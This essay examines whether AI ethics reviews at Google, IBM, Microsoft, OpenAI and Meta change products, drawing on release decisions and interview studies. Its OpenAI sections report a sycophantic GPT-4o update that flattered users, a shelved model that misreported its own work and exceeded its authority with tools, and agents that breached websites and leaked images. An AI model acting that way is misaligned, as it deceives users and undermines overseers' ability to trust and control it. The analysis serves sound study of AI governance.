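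A review of research can therefore protect the public, the company or both, and the same staff may serve both purposes. Asking researchers to leave out instructions for an attack reduces harm, but asking them to soften a finding about the company's own product increases harm because it hides a fault from people who could avoid it. Reviewers should explain each requested change in writing and say whether it protects the public, the company or both.

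### How reviews fail

Many reviews come too late. By the final week, the company has booked the advertising and promised the product to customers, so people will consider only small changes. The photo app's testers, for example, reported its mistake about crying children only two days before release. Raji and colleagues begin their audit at the planning stage for this reason. A company should hold one review before it builds the product, when it can still easily decide not to, and another before release.

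Companies also waive reviews, often by deciding that a release doesn't count as a launch. In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4, without waiting for approval from a safety board that the two companies had set up to review such releases. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it to the New York Times in 2024. Words such as "pilot", "preview" and "experimental" make a waiver easier to justify. A product should be reviewed before anyone outside the company uses it, whatever the company calls the release. Any exception an executive grants should have an expiry date.

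Sometimes the people who built a product also review it. They know the system best, but if they find a serious problem, they will have to miss their own deadline. Moving the review to a separate ethics team helps, but its members often lack authority and still depend on the company for their jobs. Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that an audit can become "reputation management".

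Outside auditors are more independent than internal teams, but they usually can't see a model's training data or unreleased versions. An internal team can help by giving them its test results and design history, including the objections that managers overruled.

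## Release decisions that harm findings changed, and some they did not

No large AI company appears to publish how often its reviews change a product, so outsiders have to judge the reviews by the few decisions that become public. For each decision, it helps to know what the harm was, how it was found, who decided, what changed, and whether the company had another reason for the decision, such as fear of a lawsuit or a shortage of customers.

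### Two projects that Google and IBM refused

In September 2020, Google's cloud business considered building a system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend money to. An ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers reviewed the deal and voted unanimously against it in October, according to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). The committee concluded that the system would have to learn from past data and could repeat the discrimination in it.

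The committee found this harm by thinking about the data, before anyone had built a model to test. It also decided to turn down all deals related to creditworthiness until Google had resolved such concerns. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, so it was giving up more than one client's business.

This is good evidence that a review can stop a profitable project, because the public didn't know about the proposal and so couldn't campaign against it. But Google had other reasons to refuse. US law already banned lenders from discriminating by race or sex, and New York's financial regulator was investigating complaints that Apple's credit card gave women lower limits. A committee that cared only about Google's reputation might have voted the same way. Reuters' account of the vote also comes from a member of Google's own committee.

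Google always meant the policy to be temporary, and the committee told the sales team that the company hoped to develop credit products one day. Google has since set a looser rule for its generative AI. By December 2024, its terms required human supervision when customers automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in finance and other high-risk fields. A bank can therefore build a lending system on Google's models if a loan officer oversees it. The protection this gives depends on how often the loan officer disagrees with the software.

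Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to take on a smaller project, adapting its face recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI ethics board, made up of about 20 department leaders, declined because staff could do the checks by hand without keeping anyone's photograph. If a less intrusive method does the same job, other reviewers could likewise reject the intrusive one without estimating how much harm it would do.

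IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition in 2020. In a letter to Congress that June, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, gave mass surveillance and racial profiling as reasons. Americans were then protesting against the police killing of George Floyd, which put outside pressure on IBM. CNBC reported that the business had brought in little revenue, so dropping it cost IBM little.

In August 2023, The Verge reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that would include face matching. IBM replied that this was not general-purpose face recognition and that it still opposed using the technology for mass surveillance. The contract may fit the wording of IBM's promise, but a company that gives up only "general-purpose" products can still sell the technology through contracts with individual customers.

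### Microsoft's limits on copying voices

Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice can reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. It could help people with impaired speech, but it could also be used to fake a politician's statements. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told Reuters that the company's Sensitive Uses panel debated the product for more than two years and consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fully released it in February 2021, on the conditions that the company verifies the consent of the person whose voice a customer wants to copy and that staff trained in company policy approve each purchase.

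The conditions suit the harm because a patient can easily consent to a copy of their own voice, while a forger can't get a politician's consent. The main drawback was the delay, which affected, among others, patients who could have used the product sooner. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to be careful, because its business customers would not want a product known for fraud.

Microsoft has kept the consent rule while making the technology easier to use. The version it made generally available to approved customers in 2024 needs only about a minute of speech and a recorded statement of consent. ElevenLabs was less careful when it opened its voice-copying software to the public in January 2023, and people soon used it to fake recordings of celebrities. A year later, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the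 state's primary.

The panel had foreseen the harm, but it could prevent misuse only of Microsoft's own product. This limits how much one company's restraint can protect the public, but it isn't a reason to drop the conditions.

### Labels for gender and emotion

In February 2020, Google emailed developers that its image-labelling service, Cloud Vision, would tag people as "person" instead of "man" or "woman". Business Insider reported that Google gave two reasons: nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance, and the company's AI principles commit it to avoiding unfair bias. The labels could be wrong about transgender people in particular, and any product built on the service would repeat the mistake. Google did not identify in the email who had made the decision.

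Google only had to change a word in the output, and customers who needed the old labels could train their own model. The change also spared the company some embarrassing errors, so it might have made the change even without ethical concerns.

Newer products have since made the restriction obsolete. A developer who asks a general-purpose model to describe a photograph may well get "a woman" in the answer. A company that limits one product for a good reason should check whether the reason also applies to the next one, or the harm will return.

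In 2020, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers, also blocked new services for reading emotions. Its members were worried partly because people in different cultures associate the same facial expressions with different feelings. In 2021, another committee began reviewing a service Google had sold since 2015 that sorted faces by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise.

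Google's older service, Cloud Vision, still offered likelihood scores for those four emotions in 2025, according to its documentation, although the council's objection applies to them as much as to anything new. Withdrawing a service that customers have built into their software breaks their products, a problem that does not arise when a company blocks a service before release.

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the parts of its face analysis service that were supposed to infer emotions, and those that predicted attributes such as gender and age. Crampton wrote that experts inside and outside the company had pointed out that scientists don't agree on what emotions are, that inferences may not hold across regions and groups, and that people have a strong interest in privacy. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to adapt.

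Microsoft made an exception for Seeing AI, its app for blind people. The team behind the photo-describing app could argue for one too, because blind users have to be told about expressions that sighted people can see. But the scientific objection applies to blind users too, so the team's app should still report a smile without naming an emotion.

The withdrawal also made commercial sense, since the European Union was drafting its AI Act and had singled out emotion recognition for special rules. The final law went further than the draft, and since February 2025 it has banned most uses of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools. Microsoft withdrew more than two years before the ban, so it gave up some business that was still legal.

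### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that turned out to be *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some relied on it for deeply personal advice.

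OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The update did well in most of the usual checks, including OpenAI's standard tests and an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. The decision-makers gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released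 the update.

The numbers were a poor measure of this harm. Someone about to quit a job in a rage may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that tells them to go ahead. Small trials can also miss rare harms. Suppose an update leads one user in 10,000 to make a disastrous decision in a given week. A week-long trial of 10,000 people would have a 37% chance of including no such cases, but among 500 million users there would be about 50,000 each week.

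By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fast reversal limited the damage. OpenAI could do this only because it still had a working older version and controlled the servers, whereas a company can't recall a model it has released for download.

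OpenAI says it launched the update because users who tried it liked it. It may also have wanted people to use ChatGPT more, as the New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial were more likely to return each day. Pleasing users and growing the business both favoured a launch, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed. The newspaper also reported that testers had objected that the model was too eager to validate people, which is a more specific complaint than OpenAI's account suggests.

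OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. Previously, the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, while the company used tests for false statements and deception more to track progress. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was an indirect measure or testers' judgement, and even if an A/B test looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try updates early.

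These are the right changes, but the promise to act on testers' judgement is hard to enforce. Testers will often disagree, and an executive can always decide that an objection isn't serious enough. The promise would be easier to enforce if a set number of objections automatically paused the launch.

### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new model, partly because of concerns about deception. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to introduce GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than the previous model in two ways in internal tests.

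The model was sometimes dishonest about what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority by going ahead with tasks without asking the user, and it sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model wasn't reliable enough to release.

Comparing a model with its predecessor gives reviewers a clear standard they can set before seeing the results. Reviewers could not do this for sycophancy in April 2025 because they had no measurement of it. But the predecessor may not have been safe enough, so a company also needs a fixed limit that no model may exceed.

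Jain pointed out that correcting the second fault has a downside. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes her statement that the company had to find the line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". An agent that asks permission at every step is safe but saves its user little work. The problem resembles over-refusal, and reviewers should measure both kinds of mistake here too.

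Safety staff found the faults but may not have had the power to act on them alone. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for the most dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. If OpenAI followed this process for GPT-6.1 Astra, executives made the final decision.

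OpenAI had reasons to be cautious apart from the test results. It had recently admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's. Its agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Another incident would have been very hard to defend if the model that caused it had failed its tests. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision as part of a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures caught up.

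Waiting also did OpenAI less harm than it might have, because customers already had new models to use. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models, Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI confirmed it was dropping GPT-6.1. News reports described GPT-6.1 as "scrapped", "shelved" and "delayed", and "delayed" is the most accurate description for customers.

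The day after that release, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes containing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them during internal use, and adding protections before public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", so the company was still examining at least one kind of dishonesty. Outsiders would need results from the same tests on GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 to judge how much the shelving achieved.

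The case is still the clearest public example of test results stopping a major model shortly before launch. It is also consistent with the rules OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, under which deception could block a release. But the rules don't fully explain the decision, because OpenAI was under much more pressure in September 2026 than in April 2025.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025, Horwitz reported for Reuters that Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to flirt with children and engage in romantic role play with them. The rules were in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that staff and contractors used to decide what chatbot behaviour to accept when building and training the company's products. The people who were supposed to prevent this harm had approved the document. They included Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy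 and engineering staff, according to the text that Global News published.

The standards also allowed chatbots to make statements that demean people for characteristics such as race, as PC Gamer reported, and to make up information if they added a disclaimer. According to the document, the outputs it permitted were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But a contractor who rates answers as acceptable or unacceptable has to accept whatever the rules allow, so the model learns that such answers are acceptable.

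Finding this harm took no special method, since anyone asked whether a chatbot should flirt with a child would have said no. The reviewers may not have read every example in such a long document, or they may have treated it as a technical guide to borderline cases. Meta may also have wanted livelier chatbots that people would use more. The published excerpts don't show which explanation is right.

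Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children. A representative said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which ban sexualised role play between adults and minors. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the company should never have allowed such content, according to The Decoder. Meta did not comment on the rule about demeaning statements.

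If Meta's policies already banned this behaviour, as the company said in its defence, then it had two contradictory sets of rules, and the people training its chatbots were using the wrong one. An ethics team that reviews a policy should therefore also read the instructions that contractors receive, which affect the product more directly.

Senator Edward Markey had warned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's AI chatbots in a September 2023 letter. In a later letter, Markey accused Meta of leaving the standards unchanged until Reuters exposed them. He also cited a survey by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of technology, in which 72% of teenagers said they had used AI companions at least once. Any company that offered teenagers a chatbot with a personality could have foreseen the harm of romantic conversations with minors.

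Documents from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta suggest that some staff foresaw the harm. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Meta child safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots in 2024, and the state alleges that the company's leaders rejected their advice. Meta says the state's selection of documents is misleading. If the allegation is true, the chief ethicist's approval shows only that one part of the company agreed, while staff with more relevant expertise objected.

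Meta has since changed its products as well as its rules. It first trained its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. Both changes followed the Reuters report and politicians' subsequent investigations.

### Why some findings changed the product

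The nine decisions differ in when the harm came up, what the company would lose by acting, how much pressure outsiders applied, and who could say no.

| Decision | When the harm came up | Cost of acting | Outside pressure | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google refuses a lending project | Before anyone built it | One client and a place in a large market | General concern about biased lending | A committee in the cloud business |
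| IBM refuses fever screening | Before anyone adapted the system | One client | Growing criticism of face recognition | The AI ethics board |
| Microsoft limits voice copying | Before full release | More than two years' delay and some lost sales | Concern about deepfakes | The Sensitive Uses panel, which consulted the president |
| Google drops gender labels | After release | Very low | Criticism of biased image software | Google did not say |
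| Google holds back emotion services | Before release for new ones, after it for the old one | Low for new ones, higher for the old one | Scientific criticism | The senior review council |
| Microsoft withdraws emotion recognition | After release | Customers lost a feature | Scientific criticism and a draft EU law | The company's leaders |
| OpenAI launches the GPT-4o update | Before release, as a vague doubt | Delaying one update | Little until users complained | The company's leaders, but not the testers |
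| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Shortly before launch | A better model, for several weeks | Strong, after a series of incidents | Probably the company's leaders |
| Meta approves its chatbot standards | While staff wrote and approved the rules | Possibly less engaging chatbots | A senator's letter, then a news report | The staff who approved them |

Early findings are easier to act on, as the refusals at Google and IBM suggest, but timing doesn't explain everything. OpenAI ignored doubts about the GPT-4o update before launching it in 2025, yet in 2026 it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra only weeks before the planned release. The bigger difference between these two decisions was the quality of the evidence. Measurements of the GPT-4o update favoured launching, and the objection was only a feeling, whereas the objection to Astra came from the measurements. An ethics team that suspects a new kind of harm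 should quickly build a test for it, even a crude one.

Most of the companies that acted gave up little by doing so. The largest losses were a possible market for Google, because of its lending policy, and several weeks for the developer of GPT-6.1 Astra. None of these companies gave up a product that brought in much of its revenue. A person whom the software would have misjudged benefits just as much when the company gives up little. But these cases don't show what a company would do if the harm came from its main product.

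Outside pressure played some part in almost every decision, though the ethics teams still mattered. A reporter can embarrass a company about face recognition, but someone inside has to know which client is asking for it and propose a better way to do the job. Pressure works best on harms that outsiders can see. Google's lending project was secret, so only an internal committee could have stopped it.

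A company needs reviewers who can block a release and who know enough about the people at risk to recognise when they should. The GPT-4o testers couldn't block the release, so their doubts were only advice. The staff who approved Meta's standards could presumably have refused, but they didn't. For Meta's chatbots, the company needs to give child safety specialists a veto.

Some restrictions also weakened over time. Google's ban on credit deals and IBM's withdrawal from face recognition did not rule out later business, and general-purpose models can supply the labels that Google removed. Companies could slow this weakening by making someone responsible for each restriction, setting a date to review it, and publicly explaining any decision to loosen it.

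### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Companies tell reporters about the projects they turn down, while failures usually become public through leaks, lawsuits or user complaints. Eight of the nine decisions are known mainly from what the companies themselves said. Google, Microsoft and IBM let their ethics chiefs describe the companies' refusals to Reuters. OpenAI gave the Wall Street Journal an interview about GPT-6.1 Astra and explained the GPT-4o update only after users had noticed the problem. The exception is Meta's standards, which the company would probably never have published.

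Suppose two companies each review 1,000 products. The first changes 200 of them to prevent harm and wrongly approves ten, while the second changes 20 and wrongly approves 100. If each company announces its four proudest decisions and a reporter obtains one embarrassing document from each, the public will know of four successes and one failure at both. Outsiders could not tell from this that the first company's reviews are far better.

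The sample also leaves out ordinary work. An engineer who adds a warning after talking with the ethics team won't make the news, nor will a manager who drops a bad idea before the review. Such changes may prevent more harm than the famous refusals. Harm can go unreported too, since a product that gives slightly worse advice to one group of users can do damage for years without a leak or a scandal.

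Even a well-documented decision is hard to interpret without knowing the reviewers' other decisions. Google's committee voted unanimously against the lending project, but that vote would mean much more if the committee had rejected 30 of the 100 deals it saw that year than if it had rejected one.

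## What studies of ethics workers show about their influence

Besides examining the few release decisions that become public, researchers judge ethics teams by asking ethics workers, under a promise of anonymity, what happens to their findings. The answers cover ordinary products that never make the news, but the workers have a stake in how useful their work appears, and many never see the final decision being made.

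### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The researchers, one of whom worked at Google, approached more than 150 people. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample may be missing some of the people with the most relevant information.

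Most participants found product teams friendly but ran into trouble when a recommendation would take time. Leaders set the launch dates, and product managers controlled the staff and money needed to relabel a dataset or test a model on different groups. Teams often asked for ethics advice after training a model, when they could change little. Participants had better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage.

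Metrics were a second barrier. Companies judge teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users, which rarely reflect harm. An intern whom the researchers call James worked at a company that depended on keeping people engaged. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw such concrete evidence while he was there. Engineers who tried fairness tools wanted to know what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

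The third barrier was frequent reorganisation. James's team had three bosses in three months, and he couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried. Reorganisations hurt ethics workers more than most employees, because they lack formal authority and depend on colleagues who know and trust them.

Ali and colleagues describe the result as *decoupling*, where a company's policies, daily practices and outcomes no longer match. A company can publish principles and employ people to run fairness tests without the tests affecting what it sells. The researchers call staff who try to close this gap by persuasion "ethics entrepreneurs", and the role is risky. One participant who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to discover a serious problem near a launch and have to become a whistleblower without any protection.

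The researchers also interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

The researchers contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies from acquaintances can't represent the industry, but any company could ask all its product managers the same question in an afternoon.

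### Measuring a harm and fixing it

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) distinguished whether ethics workers had established their practices from whether those practices changed products. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell to businesses.

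Many participants had established practices. Some companies had release procedures with several checkpoints and required documents. One ethics team had added a fairness measure to the software that engineers used for A/B tests, but a participant said of it, "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

Ethics workers had much more control over measuring harms than over reducing them. Measuring a harm doesn't interfere with anyone's work, whereas reducing it can mean removing a feature or delaying a launch. Participants could talk at length about how they found problems, but often admitted they knew little about how product teams used the results.

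One applied scientist who joined a major launch to help reduce its harms was given three months before the product shipped and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Ahlawat and colleagues found that such procedures strengthen an ethics team's position in negotiations, but this company had set the launch date before anyone had looked for harms.

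The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and outputs because people could misuse them, while the product team considered the feature a selling point. The product team kept the feature but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. An outsider would have seen only the feature and might have concluded that the ethics team had achieved nothing.

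Several of the study's most vivid examples come from this one scientist, so they show what can happen better than they show how often it happens. The broader finding has wider support, since 12 participants described having limited insight into product decisions or limited influence over them. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure may overstate the problem, because it would include an auditor whose client rejected one suggestion out of fifty.

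Two participants in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues said that companies had known about certain faults in generative AI products before release but had given them low priority. The faults later dominated the news. A better chart for anticipating harm would not have helped in these cases, because the staff had already foreseen it.

Some ethics workers didn't want the final say. One thought product managers should decide, since a model also has to be useful and affordable. That is reasonable if the manager compares the harms with the benefits and is willing to delay the release because of what the tests find.

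### The arguments that move product teams

Ethics workers who can't give orders have to persuade, and Ahlawat and colleagues found three arguments that work, the most effective being regulation. One participant said that one lawyer calling something a legal requirement can override any amount of disagreement from executives. A law means the company could be fined over a harm that might otherwise seem speculative.

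The second argument is that ethics work improves the product. A participant in the study by Ali and colleagues rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This approach works well for faults that drive customers away, such as false or insulting answers.

The third is a crisis, such as an election, public unrest or bad press, when managers let ethics teams make changes that they would normally resist. Some of the changes last. One engineer's emergency tool for distinguishing kinds of sensitive content led to a broader project.

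Each argument leaves some harms out, as the photo-describing app illustrates.

| Argument | A harm it would help with | A harm it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The app reads out strangers' names, which may break privacy law | The app gives vaguer descriptions of clothes worn in some cultures, which probably breaks no law |
| Product quality | The app misreads doses, so users stop trusting it | The app insults strangers in the background, who aren't customers |
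| Crisis | A newspaper reports that a user took the wrong dose | Users take slightly wrong doses and nobody makes the connection |

The phrase "minimum viable ethics" describes the work that remains when ethics workers can pursue only the harms that fit these arguments. It plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. A product manager who worked on fairness told the researchers there was "virtually no way" to start work on a problem if it carried no legal risk in the near or medium term and fixing it would seriously hurt the product's results.

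Small groups of users do badly under this system, because a team that justifies its work by the number of users it helps will struggle to defend a project for a few thousand people. Legal work can also displace a team's other work. One participant's team used to explain AI systems to users but had switched to regulatory compliance, and the participant felt that the team now served the company instead of the people using its products.

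Ethics teams should still use the three arguments, because reducing a harm for commercial reasons still reduces it. But they should also list the serious harms that fit none of the arguments and take that list to an executive above the product team. Otherwise people will stop discussing those harms without anyone having decided to accept them.

### What has become routine since 2023

The interviews for both studies took place in 2023 or earlier. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, an August 2026 review of 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, gives a broader and more recent picture.

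The review found that enthusiasts improvised most ethics work before 2023. Developers discovered biases by chance or began a fairness check after an informal chat with colleagues. More recent studies describe specialist jobs, in-house procedures for fairness testing, and regular use of published toolkits. Companies have turned voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits. Practitioners also involve users in testing and red-teaming more than they used to, though usually after the main features are finished.

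More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give ethics work lower priority than other AI development. A similar number found that the people assigned to it often lack the necessary expertise. Some developers ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model. Review boards that include outsiders remain rare, and those that exist often have no clear power.

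Companies can adopt documentation without changing much else. The review warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the forms and committees that regulators expect but carries on as before. Earlier research described the same pattern in employment. After the United States banned discrimination at work, employers set up personnel procedures, and courts came to treat them as evidence of good conduct even where practices had not changed. Researchers later found a similar pattern in privacy.

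The photo app's engineers could record that it makes more mistakes on pictures of teenagers, and a reviewer could approve the section on age because it is complete, so that the app ships with the fault. The document would be accurate, but it would protect the company better than it protects the teenagers. A reviewer can prevent this by requiring the team to state beside each finding what it changed, or who decided to change nothing and why.

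Some companies have made good documentation part of their staff's performance targets. This addresses an old complaint that nobody gets credit for writing it, but it rewards people for the document whether or not anyone acts on it.

The review covers 161 studies, but its evidence is weaker than that number suggests. Only two studies ran controlled experiments. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants, and only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. An experiment like Boyd's, which gave some engineers a datasheet and others none, can show whether the datasheet made a difference. Interviews can show how ethics workers explain their successes and failures, but not what a product would have been like without those workers.

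The apparent progress since 2023 could also partly reflect who agreed to talk, since companies with better programmes may be more willing to let researchers in. One study avoided part of this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They did think that people were taking AI ethics more seriously, which is evidence that attitudes had changed but doesn't show whether products had.

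Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind it covers. Microsoft benefits if people believe the industry has improved, although the review openly describes what hasn't. A bigger limitation is that most of the studies concern older predictive systems. The review calls for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the developers of the most capable models are the least studied.

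### How teams lost their standing

Ethics teams can also lose influence suddenly. The best-known case began with a paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from training data too large to document, and produce fluent text that people mistake for understanding.

In November 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. In early December, Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, said that the paper ignored relevant research and the team had submitted it too late for proper review. Other researchers at the company replied that Google often approved papers at short notice.

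Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, which meant the Ethical AI team had lost both its leaders within three months. Google said she had moved confidential files outside the company. She had been searching her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

The dispute was about a paper, not a product launch, but it affected people who worked on products. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru's departure as evidence that people from marginalised backgrounds take a risk when they speak up.

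Companies disbanded more ethics teams as they cut costs and rushed to release generative AI. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. The team had helped designers turn the company's principles into product features. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's AI rules. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products.

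Similar changes continued in 2025. OpenAI merged its Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers whose work included reducing sycophancy, into the larger group that refines its models after initial training. In October, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation as it replaced manual reviews with automated ones.

In February 2026, researchers who had worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly and warned of the risks, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to put one executive in charge of both research and safety.

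The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that in both accounts, separate leaders now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The disagreement is partly about whether this still counts as a team, but there is also the practical question of who notices dangers that span more than one subject.

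In late August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described a plan to move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind to the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises a concern about losing access.

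The fear about access is plausible, because Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams inside engineering departments learned about product plans earlier and could set their priorities accordingly. A policy department might compensate by knowing more about regulation, since product teams find regulatory arguments hardest to ignore. But its main job is to defend the company's interests to governments, which makes it awkward for an ethics team there to report that a model is dangerous.

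A reorganisation is therefore only a warning sign. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the reported end of the Preparedness team, so its safety staff could evidently still affect a release. Microsoft's reviews also continued after 2023. Moving specialists into product teams can help if they keep the time and freedom to object.

### Influence that nobody sees

The interviews may understate ethics teams' influence, because a product team that expects a review may drop a risky feature before submitting the design, without the reviewers ever hearing of it. Ahlawat and colleagues found some support for this at one company, where the responsible AI review had become as routine as the privacy and security reviews, and product teams had to think about harms in advance because they knew it was coming. Some participants also said that senior leaders seemed to read the documents closely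 and questioned results that looked cherry-picked.

But a useless review would also produce few refusals, so a company that makes this argument needs evidence for it. The argument also depends on product teams knowing that the ethics team exists, and five of the six product managers who answered Ali and colleagues did not know.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that anticipation can also work in the other direction, with ethics workers narrowing their requests because they expected product teams to refuse. This narrowing is as invisible as the improvements, so a record in which the product team accepted every recommendation could mean that the ethics team is powerful, or that it asks for very little because it expects refusal.

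A company could find out which effect is larger. Some companies in the study made their release reviews optional at first and compulsory later. A company that introduces a review one division at a time could compare early designs from divisions that expect the review with those from divisions that don't yet. If the review works through anticipation, the divisions that expect it should include more safeguards before any reviewer comments. The company could also ask ethics staff to write down what they would recommend before they negotiate, then compare that with what they requested.

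### A practical test of influence

Someone judging an ethics team from inside the company, or with access to its records, can look for five things. Each has a weaker version that is easy to mistake for it.

| What to look for | Good evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Findings dated before the decision | A test report that reached the release reviewers four weeks before launch | A system card published on launch day |
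| A person able to block a release | A named person who has put a release on hold | An ethics lead who attends the meeting |
| A record of changes and refusals | Counts of products approved unchanged, changed, restricted, delayed and declined | The number of reviews |
| Retests after fixes | The same test before and after, plus new attempts to cause the harm | A note that the product team has dealt with it |
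| Ethics results in the product team's own targets | A product manager's bonus depends partly on the error rate for the worst-served group | The ethics team has a target for completed documents |

The applied scientist's company had guidelines and release procedures, so it would have looked good in the right-hand column. It would have failed the second item on that launch because nobody on the ethics side could change the date. A company that has the other four items but nobody who can block a release relies on the product team's goodwill.

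The record is most useful when it includes findings the company overruled. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest tracking how often a bias measure crosses its limit and the company approves the update anyway. If 50 updates cross the limit in a year and the company ships 45 of them unchanged, either the limit is too strict or the company is ignoring it, and someone should have to explain. Without the record, the company could truthfully report that it tests every update for bias without revealing that it ships most of the updates that cross the limit.

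Outsiders can rarely check all five. They can sometimes check the dates, as with SecureBio's timeline of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra, and they can ask a company for its counts. Employees can check more. Someone applying to join an ethics team could reasonably ask when the team last stopped something.

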